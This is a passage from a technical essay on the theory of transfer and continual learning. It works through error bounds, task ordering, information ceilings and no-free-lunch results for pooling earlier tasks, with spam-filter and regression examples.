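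### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the spam filter to introduce the best-known of these theorems. Each task has a distribution of inputs and a rule that labels every input yes or no. For any model,

target error ≤ source error + distance between the input distributions + disagreement between the labels.

The distance can be *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If 30% of the group's messages mention money and 40% of the new user's do, the total variation is at least 0.10. The disagreement is the share of inputs that the two rules label differently.

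Suppose the filter is wrong on 8% of the group's messages, the total variation is 0.10, and the new user would label 5% of the group's messages differently. The proof then takes two steps:

1. Keep the group's messages, but judge the filter by the new user's labels. The filter can only be wrong where it was already wrong or where the two sets of labels differ, so its error is at most 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. This is the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route.
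2. Replace the group's messages with the new user's. "The filter is wrong by the new user's labels" is an event, so its probability changes by at most the total variation. The error is therefore at most 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.23.

The steps also work in the opposite order, and the disagreement is then measured as a share of the new user's messages. Both versions of the bound hold, so the bound can use the smaller disagreement. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the bound this way for two tasks in a sequence. Ben-David and colleagues used a distance twice as large as total variation, but the proof only needs total variation.

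Tian's university slides, *Lecture 2* (2024), turn the bound into one on excess error, which is how far a model's target error is above the lowest reachable. For a model trained only on the source task, the excess error is at most twice the distance, plus twice the disagreement, plus a term that shrinks as source data grow. In the spam example, the bound still allows an excess error of 0.30 however much source data there is.

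This argument applies to a model that has not yet trained on the target task, so it limits the transfer that the zero-shot measure (a) captures. Training on target examples can change the model so much that its earlier source error no longer helps predict its target error.

### Why a ceiling cannot prove harm

Suppose a filter trained from scratch on the new user's email would be wrong 15% of the time. The old filter's error is at most 23%, so it could be better or worse than the fresh one. It might be wrong on only 3% of the group's messages by the new user's labels, if its mistakes include every message on which the new user disagrees with the group. Proving that transfer helps requires an upper bound on the old filter's error below 15%, and proving that it harms requires a lower bound above 15%.

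The triangle inequality can give a lower bound on the error when the two rules often disagree. If they disagree on 60% of the group's messages and the filter disagrees with the group's rule on only 8%, the filter must disagree with the new user's rule on at least 52%. Its error on the new user's own messages can be at most 10 points lower, so it is at least 42%. Using the old filter unchanged would then certainly be worse than starting from scratch.

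Even so, a learner that keeps training might benefit. If the new user marked as spam everything the group wanted to keep, and vice versa, the disagreement would be 100%, but the learner would only need to swap the two answers.

Wang, Wu and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the bound that negative transfer disappears if and only if the distance and the disagreement are both zero. Neither direction follows. If both are zero, a source model with 20% error still has 20% error on the target task, and a model trained from scratch on more data might reach 15%. When both are large, the bound is high, but the actual error may still be small.

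Wang, Wu and colleagues also present a theorem that dissimilar tasks cause negative transfer and that only highly similar tasks can help. They cite six earlier works for it but don't prove it, and their own experiments fit it only loosely. Their method gave each task its own small part of a network, froze that part after training, and let later tasks reuse the frozen weights. On five image sequences that they class as dissimilar, it beat separate networks for each task by 0.4, 1.3 and 4.8 percentage points on three and lost by 2.2 and 0.1 points on the other two. The method forgets nothing, so these differences are close to measure (b). Some of the gain may come from using small sub-networks, which can generalise better even without earlier tasks.

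Four other sequences had tasks that they class as similar, such as deciding whether one particular celebrity is smiling in a photograph. On these, their method gained 10.6 points on average. But on a sequence of twenty celebrities, three competing methods that reuse what a network learned earlier did 1.8 to 3.5 points worse than separate networks. So similar tasks can hurt and dissimilar ones can help, depending on the method. (Their similarity test uses a different distance, the Wasserstein distance between the network's internal features, which their proof doesn't cover.)

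### Measuring the distance

Total variation is hard to estimate because it covers every possible event. Two samples of one person's email will rarely share a message, so the event "is one of these exact thousand messages" separates them perfectly, even though the person's email hasn't changed. Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only differences that matter to the models in use. Their distance compares how often any two models in the class disagree on source inputs and on target inputs.

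In practice, researchers estimate this distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimate ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than guessing, to 2, when it makes no errors. If it misclassifies 40% of each kind, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4. The bound uses half of this, 0.2, which can be calculated without target labels.

Another term, λ, replaces the disagreement and accounts for the labels. It is the lowest combined error that a single model can reach on the two tasks. If one filter could serve the group with 3% error and the new user with 4%, λ would be 0.07. Estimating λ takes labelled target data, and a learner with enough of these would hardly need the source task. So a learner can use the bound to detect that the inputs look different, but not to confirm that the labels agree. In their experiments, Ben-David and colleagues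 assumed that λ was small enough to ignore.

Those experiments trained a linear classifier to sort Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware into positive and negative. Clothing was always the target task, and the classifier did worse when its source reviews came from a more distant category. The bound's values were too large to be useful, since for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error of a coin flip. But the bound's shape was informative, because the mix of source and target data that minimised it also gave low test error.

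Ben-David and colleagues worked out the best weighting of source and target data for a learner that fits one model to both. If A is the total distance, λ included, and d measures the complexity of the model class, source data stop being useful once the learner has about d/A² target examples. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, chosen to resemble the review experiment, the threshold is about 3,130. Beyond it, the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source data, however many source examples there are. Halving the distance raises the threshold fourfold, to about 12,500. With 1,000 target reviews and 1,000 source reviews, the best weight on the target reviews is 72%. With 100,000 source reviews it falls to about 8%, though each target review still counts about eight times as much as a source review.

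Similarly, Hernandez and colleagues found that pre-training on English stopped helping small models learn Python once they had enough code to train on. But the threshold applies only to a learner that uses a single model for both tasks. One that takes features from the source task and fits a new final layer doesn't have to reproduce the source task's answers. Ben-David and colleagues point out that bounds like Baxter's can be useful even when the best models for the tasks differ greatly, although these bounds require labelled data from every task.

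### When the order of the tasks matters

In a longer sequence, the distances between consecutive tasks depend on the order of the tasks. Pentina, Sharmanska and Lampert (2015), in *Curriculum Learning of Multiple Tasks*, proved a bound that accounts for this order. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, which grows as the learner moves away from a starting point chosen before seeing the data. Here the starting point for each task is the solution to the previous one.

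Their models are linear, with one vector of weights w per task. Let n be the number of tasks and m the typical number of examples per task (the harmonic mean). With high probability, half the average error over the n tasks is at most

the average over tasks of [training error + |w − previous w|² / (2√m)] + terms that don't depend on the order.

The training error here is a smoothed version that also penalises correct answers given with little confidence. The order of the tasks matters because the bound depends on the squared distances between successive solutions. Suppose each solution is a single number, the learner starts at 0, and three tasks with 100 examples each have their solutions at 1, 2 and 3. In the order 1, 2, 3, the squared distances add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which adds 0.05 to the bound. In the order 3, 1, 2, they add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, which adds 0.23. The bound is on half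 the error, so the difference between the two orders is twice as large in the bound on the error itself.

The bound holds for every order, so the learner may compare orders on its data and choose the one with the lowest bound. Trying all of them would take too long, since ten tasks have 3.6 million orders. Pentina and colleagues instead choose one task at a time, each time picking the one with the lowest sum of training error and distance from the last solution.

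They tested this on photographs of eight kinds of animal. For each animal they made five tasks, ranging from the pictures people found easiest to recognise to those they found hardest, with 42 training images per task. For all eight animals, learning the tasks in the chosen order gave a lower average error than learning them separately, jointly or in a random order. An order from easiest to hardest by human judgement was better for only two animals, chimpanzees and giant pandas. For seals and hippos, the pictures people found hardest were the easiest for the classifier.

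The bound is very loose here. With five tasks, 42 images each and 95% confidence, the terms that don't depend on the order allow an error of 72%, which is worse than guessing. The bound still ranked the orders fairly well. Across all 120 possible orders, the correlation between its value and the test error was between 0.49 and 0.77 for seven animals, but −0.05 for chimpanzees. Choosing an order by distance alone worked almost as well as using the whole formula, while choosing by training error alone was worse for every animal. This is decent evidence that the distance between solutions matters, at least for linear models with little data.

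A second experiment had ten tasks about shoes, such as whether a shoe is shiny, sporty or high-heeled.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Each task learned separately | 10.34% |
| All tasks learned jointly | 10.37% |
| One sequence, random order | 12.14% |
| One sequence, chosen order | 10.96% |
| Several sequences, chosen order | 9.95% |

Learning all ten tasks in one sequence caused negative transfer, even in the chosen order. Letting the learner start a new sequence whenever no existing one looked promising produced a small gain instead. The learner formed 4.6 sequences on average, and the longest usually linked five or six attributes, such as shiny, high-heeled, pointed and feminine.

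However, the learner needs the data for all the tasks before it can choose an order, and in sequential learning it usually can't choose the order. The bound also covers only the tasks in the sequence. An earlier paper by Pentina and Lampert, *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (2014), bounds the error on future tasks. Like Baxter, they assume that future tasks come from the same environment as the old ones.

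### Whether error falls as tasks accumulate

Benavides-Prado and Riddle (2022), in *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning*, set out to show that a learner gets better with every related task. They assume that all tasks come from one environment, that each has enough examples, and that some transformation of the inputs, drawn from a fixed set, can turn any task's data into any other's. Two identical cameras tilted at different angles would give related tasks in this sense. The learner uses the earlier tasks to learn what they all share apart from the tilt, so it needs the target task's data only to find the tilt.

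Their bound puts the target error within 2(ε₁ + ε₂) of the lowest reachable error, where ε₁ shrinks with more target data and ε₂ shrinks with more source data. For ε₁ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 94,000 target examples if the remaining choice, such as the tilt, has complexity 1, and about 645,000 if the learner has to search a class of complexity 10 instead. The saving is large, but both numbers are far larger than such simple tasks need in practice.

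Adding tasks can improve this guarantee by reducing the complexity that determines how many examples each source task needs. If the complexity falls from 10 to 1, reaching ε₂ = 0.1 takes about 117,000 examples per source task instead of 970,000. With a fixed number of examples per task, lower complexity reduces ε₂, which lowers the ceiling. Once the complexity reaches its minimum, adding tasks no longer improves the guarantee in this way.

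A lower upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error. Benavides-Prado and Riddle prove that the error on a target task after more than n source tasks is at most the error after n tasks plus two allowances, one for each stage. If both allowances are 0.05, the error could rise from 0.20 after five tasks to 0.30 after ten without violating the theorem.

The theorem for the whole sequence has a similar problem, because its allowance is a sum that grows with the number of tasks. If each transfer has an allowance of 0.01, the total is 0.135 per task for ten tasks and 1.485 per task for a hundred, and the second figure is more than the largest possible error. Benavides-Prado and Riddle describe the bound as improving with more tasks because the gap between its two sides widens, but a wider gap makes an upper bound weaker.

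They tried the idea on a small network that learned simple functions from 30 noisy points each. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation that a model explains. Earlier training on the line −3x + 10 raised R² for −3x − 5 from 0.874 to 0.892. Training on both of these lines raised it for −6x − 12 from 0.896 to 0.914. Each of these lines is a shifted or stretched version of the others, so the tasks are related as the theory requires. The function x² is not related to a line in this way, so the theorems don't cover it, and earlier training on a line cut its R² from 0.78 to 0.43. The gains are only slightly larger than the spread between repeated runs, while the loss is several times that spread.

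In *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Friedman and Meir (2024) replace the transformations with a measure of how the tasks' losses vary together. Their learner assigns a probability to every model and shifts probability towards models with a low loss, first on the source task and then on the target task. A parameter λ (unrelated to the λ above) controls how far it shifts. The *transfer loss* is the models' average target loss, weighted by their final probabilities.

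Their similarity measure is the covariance, over models picked before any training, of a quantity that is near 1 for models with a low loss and near 0 for models with a high one. If the covariance is negative, models that do well on one task tend to do badly on the other, and these bounds don't apply. If it is zero or more, the transfer loss is at most the average loss of untrained models, plus a term that vanishes as target data grow. That is a very weak promise. A stronger one holds when the covariance is at least e^(−c), for losses between 0 and 1 and m target examples:

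transfer loss ≤ λ/(8m) + c/λ.

Suppose one model in a hundred gets everything right on both tasks, and the others get everything wrong. The covariance is then about 0.0099, so c is about 4.6. With λ = 100 and 1,000 target examples, the transfer loss is at most 0.0125 + 0.046, or about 0.06. But a learner with no earlier experience would also find the good models from 1,000 examples. The transfer loss isn't measured relative to training from scratch, so even a tight bound on it doesn't show whether the source task helped.

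### A ceiling from information

A short calculation puts a ceiling on the gain itself. It applies to an ideal learner, called *Bayes-optimal*, which starts with probabilities for every possible target task, updates them correctly and always chooses the strategy with the best expected score. Call the target task τ and the data from earlier tasks D. Their *mutual information* I(τ;D) measures how much D reduces the uncertainty about τ on average. It is zero if they are independent. If scores lie between 0 and 1, and I is in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), then

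average gain from D ≤ √(I(τ;D)/2).

The score can be accuracy after training or average success during training. A strategy is a complete plan for the target task, including how to learn from its examples. The proof compares the strategy that the learner would choose without D with the one it chooses after seeing D:

1. Judged by the learner's initial beliefs, the new strategy can't score better than the old one. Averaged over all possible D, the updated beliefs equal the initial ones, so the old strategy's average score doesn't depend on which of the two sets of beliefs is used. The average gain is therefore at most the difference between the new strategy's score under the updated beliefs and its score under the initial ones.
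2. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, this difference is at most the total variation between the two sets of beliefs.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(K/2), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the beliefs have moved. The average of K over all D is exactly I(τ;D), and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.

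With I = 0.02, earlier tasks can raise the score by at most 0.1 on average. This limit is nearly as tight as it can be. Suppose the target task is a single yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at first, and D makes one of them 60% likely. The learner's chance of being right rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1. The mutual information is 0.0201 nats, which gives a limit of 0.1003. At 2 nats or more, the limit is at least 1 and rules out nothing.

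Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a similar-looking bound, √(2I/n) for n earlier tasks, that holds for any rule by which an agent updates itself. Here, though, I is the information that the updated agent contains about those tasks. The bound limits the average difference between the agent's score on the tasks it has seen and its score on the whole distribution of tasks. With 100 tasks and 0.5 nats, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. The bound doesn't limit how much better the agent does than a fresh one. The less an agent has absorbed about particular tasks, the closer the bound keeps its score on them to its score on new ones. This conflicts with Majumdar's conclusion that observed gains can't reliably certify broad transfer when I is small.

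The ceiling on the ideal learner's gain seems to fail for the earlier box with two kinds of coin. Once the box is fixed, each coin is drawn independently, so earlier coins carry no information about the next one. I is therefore zero, and so is the ceiling, yet experience with the box greatly reduced the number of tosses needed. Majumdar's own definition of general intelligence also requires experience to improve performance on new tasks, even though the tasks are all drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

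Both results are correct because they concern different learners. If I is zero because the box is fixed, the ideal learner's initial beliefs must describe that box. It already knows that coins come in two kinds, so earlier coins teach it nothing useful. A learner that doesn't know which box it has is uncertain about something all the coins share, so under its beliefs, earlier coins carry information about the next one.

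Suppose there are two equally likely environments. In one, the right answer to each task is "yes" 90% of the time, and in the other it is "no" 90% of the time. Many earlier tasks reveal the environment, which raises the learner's chance of being right on the next task from 0.5 to 0.9. If I is calculated from the learner's beliefs before it knew the environment, it is about 0.37 nats, and the ceiling is 0.43, just above the actual gain of 0.4. If I is calculated with the environment fixed, it is zero.

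Anyone using the ceiling must therefore say whose uncertainty the quantity I describes. The ceiling also assumes that the learner draws every possible conclusion from what it knows, with unlimited computation. A neural network with random weights doesn't do this, so earlier training can help it even where the ideal learner would gain nothing, for example by giving it features that would take a long time to compute from scratch.

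## The view that a learner often cannot tell which earlier tasks to use

The ceiling from information assumes an ideal learner that starts with correct beliefs about how tasks relate. A real learner usually has only its data. If ten of its thousand earlier tasks would help a great deal with the new one, it has to find out which ten. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, proved that under some conditions no method can do this from the data alone, and that the learner may do no better than if it had ignored its earlier tasks.

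The proof covers a case that looks easy. Every task is to assign a yes-or-no label, and the same classifier is best for all of them, so the tasks have none of the disagreement that counts against a source task in the distance bounds. They differ only in which inputs are common and how noisy the labels are.

### What a source example is worth

Hanneke and Kpotufe measure how useful a source task is by its *transfer exponent*, ρ. A source has exponent ρ if every classifier in the class satisfies

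target excess error ≤ C × (source excess error)^(1/ρ),

where C is a constant. Take C = 2 and a classifier with an excess error of 1% on the source. Its excess error on the target is then at most 2% if ρ = 1, at most 20% if ρ = 2, and at most 0.02% if ρ = ½. If ρ is infinite, doing well on the source guarantees nothing.

For example, suppose a spam filter scores each message and only has to learn the cut-off above which a message is spam. The right cut-off is 0.5 for every user. A new user's scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.6 misclassifies 10% of that user's messages.

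If the source users' scores fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the same cut-off is wrong on 5% of their messages. The target error is never more than twice the source error, so ρ = 1. The learner can find the cut-off from the source users' messages, though it needs about twice as many as it would from target users. The total variation between the two groups of scores is 0.5, so the distance bound would still allow an error of 50% however much source data there was.

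Now suppose that the source users get fewer messages near the correct cut-off, with the frequency of messages proportional to their distance from it. A cut-off of 0.6 is then wrong on 2% of their messages and a cut-off of 0.51 on 0.02%, compared with 10% and 1% for the new user. The target error is proportional to the square root of the source error, so ρ = 2.

If the new user is instead the source and these users are the target, the exponent ρ changes to ½, because the new user gets plenty of messages in the region that determines the cut-off. Total variation can't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

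For a single source task with n_P examples and a target task with n_D examples, the lowest excess error that a learner can guarantee is of order

(n_P^(1/ρ) + n_D)^(−1/(2−β)).

The term n_P^(1/ρ) is the number of target examples that the source data replace, which is the idea behind measure (d). Ignoring constants, 10,000 source examples replace 10,000 target examples if ρ = 1, 100 if ρ = 2 and 10 if ρ = 4. If ρ = ½, 100 source examples replace 10,000 target examples. Hanneke and Kpotufe call ρ below 1 super-transfer. They had introduced the exponent in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020), where they also proved that with one source a learner can always reach this rate without knowing ρ.

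The other parameter, β, lies between 0 and 1 and describes the noise in the labels. Every classifier must satisfy

share of inputs on which it differs from the best classifier ≤ C′ × (its excess error)^β.

At β = 1, a classifier that gives the wrong answer on 10% of inputs must have an excess error of similar size. This is the case if the labels are always right, or if they are right at least 60% of the time on every input. At β = 0, the condition imposes no restriction, so labels can be arbitrarily close to coin flips, and a classifier can be wrong on 10% of inputs with almost no excess error. With 10,000 target examples and no earlier tasks, the achievable excess error is about 0.0001 at β = 1, 0.002 at β = 0.5 and 0.01 at β = 0.

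### Why a ranking is enough

With many source tasks, the learner has to decide which of them to pool, meaning which datasets to merge and treat as one. Hanneke and Kpotufe sort the tasks by exponent, smallest first, and count the target itself as a task with ρ = 1. If the learner knows the exponents, and none is below 1, the lowest excess error it can guarantee is, up to constants and logarithms, the smallest value over t of

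(number of examples in the first t tasks)^(−1/((2−β) × average exponent of those tasks)).

Suppose β = 0, there are no target data, and every source has 10 examples. Ten sources have exponent ρ = 1 and a thousand have ρ = 3. Pooling the ten good sources gives an error of 100^(−1/2) = 0.10. Pooling everything gives 10,100 examples with an average exponent of about 2.98, and the error rises to about 0.21. The learner would do better to discard the 99% of its data that comes from the weaker sources, even though every task has the same best classifier. Matching the ten good sources would take about 100,000 of the weaker ones.

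With 1,010 sources there are about 10^304 ways of choosing which to pool, but the formula only considers 1,010 of them (N + 1 for N sources and a target). A learner that knows the ranking can do almost as well as one that knows the exponents themselves:

1. For each t, it pools the t best-ranked tasks and finds the classifier with the fewest errors on that pool.
2. It keeps every classifier whose error on the pool is so close to the lowest that chance could explain the difference.
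3. It returns any classifier that it has kept for every t.

The best classifier very probably passes the test for every pool, so the learner will have a classifier to return. Any classifier it returns has passed the test for the best pool too, so it is about as good as one trained on that pool. The learner does not need to know which pool is best or the value of β. The guarantee also stays the same if the ranking swaps two tasks that both belong in the best pool, or two that both belong outside it.

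If tasks drift slowly, recent ones are probably the most relevant, so a learner can rank earlier tasks by how recent they are. Hanneke and Kpotufe showed that a learner using this ranking can bring its excess error down to zero over time, even if the total variation between neighbouring tasks never shrinks.

### What goes wrong without a ranking

Suppose that β is below 1, that each source has n examples with n < 2/β − 1, and that there are enough sources. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that, for any learner without information about the exponents, there is a collection of tasks on which its average excess error is at least a constant times n_D^(−1/(2−β)), the rate it could reach from the target data alone. With no target data, its error is at least a constant. On the same collections, a learner with a ranking can make its error arbitrarily small, given enough good sources. So the possible transfer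 is very large, but the uninformed learner can count on roughly none, in the sense of measure (b).

It's easiest to see why with many sources that have only a few examples each. Suppose a million and ten email users have labelled two messages each, and the only open question is whether parcel notices are spam. (They aren't.)

- Ten careful users get nothing but parcel notices and always label them correctly.
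- A million careless users get a parcel notice one time in ten, and label it correctly 50.01% of the time.
- For the new user, half of all messages are parcel notices, and the new user labels 75% of them correctly. A filter that gives the wrong answer on parcel notices therefore has an excess error of 25 points.

A learner that knows which users are careful can settle the question with a single message. One that doesn't might look for users who gave two parcel notices the same label. All ten careful users did, but so did about 5,000 careless ones by chance, roughly half of them with the wrong label. The difference between the numbers of right and wrong pairs typically varies by about 71 by chance, so ten extra correct pairs are hard to detect. The careless users' other labels also provide slight evidence, but even a learner that uses all the data optimally gets the right answer less than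 60% of the time.

The proof again uses good sources, which always show the doubtful input with the right label, and noisy sources, which show it rarely and label it almost at random. Hanneke and Kpotufe decide at random whether each source is good or noisy, so that a learner can't tell which it is from the source's position in the list. They then show that, with a probability that doesn't shrink as sources are added, the data fit the wrong answer better than the right one. No method can therefore do well on average over these random choices, so each method must do badly on at least one particular collection of tasks.

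The proof requires n < 2/β − 1 because longer datasets reveal which sources are good. A careless user will almost never get twenty parcel notices in a row and label them all the same. The condition is strict, allowing at most two examples per task at β = 0.5 and only one at β = 0.9. The proof also needs a huge number of tasks. For the example above, where β can be as high as 0.25, it needs nearly 3,000 trillion careless users, leaving out a constant. A million already make the data almost useless, so the larger number probably reflects the method of proof more than the problem itself.

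### The best mixture depends on the target

Pooling can be right for one task and wrong for the other, even when the two tasks share a best classifier. Suppose the careless users have now labelled a million messages between them. Parcel notices make up 1% of these, and 50.05% of the notices have the right label. The new user has labelled 35 messages.

The new user's labels on parcel notices contain, on average, about 9 more right answers than wrong ones. Among the careless users' 10,000 notices, chance shifts the difference between right and wrong labels by about 100 in either direction. A learner that pools everything gets the wrong answer about 43% of the time, compared with less than 2% if it uses only the new user's 35 messages.

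Pooling is fine for the careless users. They rarely get parcel notices and their own labels are nearly random, so the wrong answer on them adds only 0.001 percentage points to their error.

Hanneke and Kpotufe proved this for every β below 1. At β = 0.5, their theorem applies with up to 35 target examples and a million source examples. As stated, it puts the pooled classifier's average excess error on the target at 25 points or more, but the proof shows only that the excess error reaches 25 points with some fixed probability. This weaker result still supports the claim. A learner that must do well on each of a hundred tasks may therefore have to pool its data differently for each one.

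### More examples per task

More data per task sometimes makes it easier to tell good sources from bad ones. Suppose a learner tosses 4,000 coins 1,000 times each. One lands heads 70% of the time and the others are fair, and the learner has to say which side the biased coin favours. If it pools all the tosses, the biased coin adds about 200 heads to a total with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the majority is wrong about 42% of the time. If it checks each coin separately, the biased one stands out with about 700 heads, since a fair coin hardly ever gets more than 570.

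*When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) analyses this kind of problem for β = 0. Its method tests each source separately and returns a classifier that no source's data rule out. Only the biased coin's data rule out an answer, and it is the wrong one. The method's error falls in proportion to 1/n, while the error from pooling doesn't fall.

However, they also proved that no number of examples per task is always enough. For β between 0 and 1, they replaced the perfect sources in the earlier proof with "fair" ones, which are only slightly better than the noisy ones. Both kinds rarely show the doubtful input and label it almost at random. The target task is identical to the fair sources, and the learner has no target data. A learner that doesn't know which sources are fair then has an excess error of at least order

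(n√N)^(−1/(2−β)).

A learner that knows which earlier tasks to use can pool the fair sources alone, and its error is smaller than that of a learner that doesn't, by a factor that grows without limit as n increases.

This holds for any n, including values above 2/β − 1, as long as the number of tasks N is at least n^(nβ/(1−β)). That number grows extremely fast:

| Examples per task | Tasks needed at β = 0.1 | Tasks needed at β = 0.5 |
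|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 10 billion |
| 20 | about 780 | about 10^26 |
| 50 | about 2.7 billion | about 10^85 |

So more data per task removes the problem if the number of tasks is fixed, but not if it can grow too. Hanneke and Xu note that pooling everything is close to optimal when N is no more than a power of the logarithm of n. The range between that and the exponential numbers in the table is an open question, and they concede that nobody is likely to have exponentially many tasks in practice.

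The failure is also milder than in the 2020 theorem, where an uninformed learner without target data can be stuck at a constant error. In the new construction, the learner's error still goes to zero as the number of tasks increases. With β = 0.5, n = 10 and ten billion tasks, about 4.6 million sources are fair and together have 46 million examples, but the uninformed learner can do no better than with about one million (up to constants). Pooling all the sources reaches the lower bound up to a logarithm, so this crude method is nearly the best available to a learner without a ranking.

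### When two sources are enough to cause trouble

These theorems need many tasks because all the tasks have the same best classifier. If the sources can differ slightly from the target, two sources are enough. In *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, Chakraborty and Maity (2026) study a learner that must estimate d numbers for the target task, such as the coefficients of a regression. The learner has n₀ target examples and n examples from each source, and the sources' true values differ from the target's by unknown amounts.

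The *intrinsic cost of adaptation* is the error of the best method that doesn't know these amounts, divided by the error of the best method that does, in the worst case. A cost of 1 means the missing knowledge makes no difference. With one source, the cost is about 1, up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed number of sources, two or more, it is of order n/(d × n₀) whenever that is above 1. For example, if d = 100 and n₀ = 50, the cost stays around 1 for sources with up to about 5,000 examples each, but rises to around 100 with 500,000 examples each.

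A rough calculation gives the same figure. Suppose the two sources give slightly different answers and only one is right. A learner with 50 target examples can't distinguish answers less than about 1/√50 apart, and choosing the wrong one adds a squared error of about 1/50, or 0.02. A learner that is told which source is right has a squared error of about d/n, or 0.0002. More source data increase the ratio between the two errors because they reduce only the second.

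Here, the learner could tell the two sources apart if it collected more target examples. With 5,000 of them, the penalty would be back to about 1. Chakraborty and Maity also found that the penalty falls if the learner knows the order of the sources, if the sources form a few clusters, or if the useless ones are far enough from the target for a simple test to reject them.

### When a learner can manage without a ranking

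In the classification setting, a learner without a ranking can also do well if the labels have little noise. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that pooling every dataset is nearly optimal for all the tasks at once when β = 1, but a learner often can't tell from its data whether β is 1. Similarly, the sequential feature learners could test their features reliably when the labels were clean but not when the noise level was unknown.

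Pooling also works if a constant fraction of all the examples, such as a half or a tenth, comes from good sources. The bound then depends on the exponents of those sources, and the rest of the data loosen it by only a constant factor. The spam example falls far short of this condition, since only 20 of about two million labels came from careful users.

Target labels help in a more limited way. With 35 labeled messages of their own, the new user could settle the question about parcel notices without anyone else's labels. The lower bound in the 2020 theorem falls as target data accumulate, but the error of a baseline trained from scratch falls just as fast, so the learner still has no guaranteed gain from earlier tasks.

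These lower bounds are all worst-case results, which show that every method fails on some collection of tasks. The collections in the proofs contain labels that are nearly random and good sources that are extremely rare, and nobody has shown that ordinary task sequences look like this. A method that makes a reasonable guess about which tasks are relevant may do well on most real sequences, even though it has no guarantee.

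A guessed ranking of the earlier tasks can avoid the theorems' lower bounds, though, only if it contains information that the samples don't, such as an engineer's knowledge of which datasets are clean. Some methods for language models rank earlier tasks by comparing the training gradients they produce. Such a ranking is subject to the same lower bounds as any other method if it depends only on the samples, but it may well include some of the missing information if it also depends on what the model learned in pre-training.

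## Does more similarity between tasks always help?

A learner that can't work out which earlier tasks are useful may rely on the ones that look most like the new task. Researchers can calculate how well this would work for a few models. With a single layer of weights, more similarity always helps, although an earlier task that is only slightly similar can be worse than no earlier task at all. In networks with a hidden layer, tasks can be similar in more than one way, and a similarity that helps at first can hurt later.

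### Linear regression, solved exactly

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived exact errors for a learner that does one linear regression after another. In task t, the output is a weighted sum of p inputs plus noise, and the learner has to find the true weights, w_t*, from n examples. The inputs are independent and normally distributed. Because n is smaller than p, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and gradient descent ends at the set closest to where it started. The learner starts the first task with all weights at zero and each later task with the weights it has just learned.

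Its error on a task is the squared distance between its weights and the true ones. The n examples correct the weights in n of the p possible directions and leave the other directions alone. On average, training therefore removes a share n/p of the squared distance to the true weights and leaves a share r = 1 − n/p:

error after training = r × (squared distance from starting weights to true weights) + noise term.

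The noise term is nσ²/(p − n − 1) for noise of variance σ², wherever the learner starts. The from-scratch baseline starts at zero, so earlier tasks help exactly when they have moved the weights closer to the new solution than zero is. After one earlier task, and without noise,

error in sequence − error from scratch = r(1 − r) × (|w₁* − w₂*|² − |w₂*|²).

A negative value means that the first task helped. (Lin and colleagues define forward transfer as this difference but describe a positive value as the benefit, which looks like a slip.)

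With 100 weights, 50 examples per task and true weights of length 1, learning the second task from scratch gives an error of 0.5. If the first task was identical, learning it beforehand lowers the error to 0.25. If the two sets of true weights are at right angles, so the tasks have nothing in common, the error rises to 0.75, because the second task's 50 examples can remove only half of the error that the first task introduced. The first task helps only when the angle is less than 60 degrees, which means a cosine above 0.5. Noise in the first task raises this threshold, and with a noise variance of 0.1 the cosine has to be above 0.6.

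The difference in error before training on the new task is the same number divided by r, so the zero-shot measure (a) and the after-training measure (b) always have the same sign here. With more examples than weights, only one set of weights fits best, so the starting point makes no difference and transfer is exactly zero.

For a longer sequence, the same step applied repeatedly gives the error on task t just after learning it:

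r^t × |w_t*|² + the sum over earlier tasks i of (n/p) × r^(t−i) × |w_i* − w_t*|² + noise.

The average error over all T tasks at the end of the sequence has a similar form:

average over tasks i of [r^T × |w_i*|² + (n/p) × r^(T−i) × (sum over k of |w_k* − w_i*|²)] + noise.

Every coefficient is positive, so if the lengths of the true weights stay fixed, both errors fall whenever any two of the tasks involved become more similar.

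In the first formula, recent tasks count for more. With n/p = ½, the last task has a weight of 0.25, the one before it 0.125, and so on. Lin and colleagues used this to adjust an existing method that reuses the two most closely related old tasks, giving the more recent one a weight of 1.2 and the other 0.8 instead of weighting them equally. Average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training rose from 74.46% to 75.31% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.34% to 96.75% on scrambled digits. Because this average includes the old tasks, part of the small gain comes from forgetting less.

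Making tasks more similar can sometimes increase forgetting. Suppose a model learns four tasks, each with half as many examples as the model has weights, and the third and fourth are unrelated to the first two. If tasks 1 and 2 are identical instead of unrelated, the final errors on them are lower by 0.25 and 0.125. But forward transfer also lowers the error on task 2 just after learning it by 0.5. Forgetting is the rise in error from that moment to the end, so the total over the two tasks goes up by 0.125. By Lin and colleagues' formula, this happens only if there are fewer than about 2.6 weights per example, and with just two tasks, similarity always reduces forgetting. They also found the four-task effect in a small convolutional network that had to decide whether a handwritten digit belonged to a given set. The more digits the first two sets had in common, the more the network forgot.

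### The same calculation for online learning

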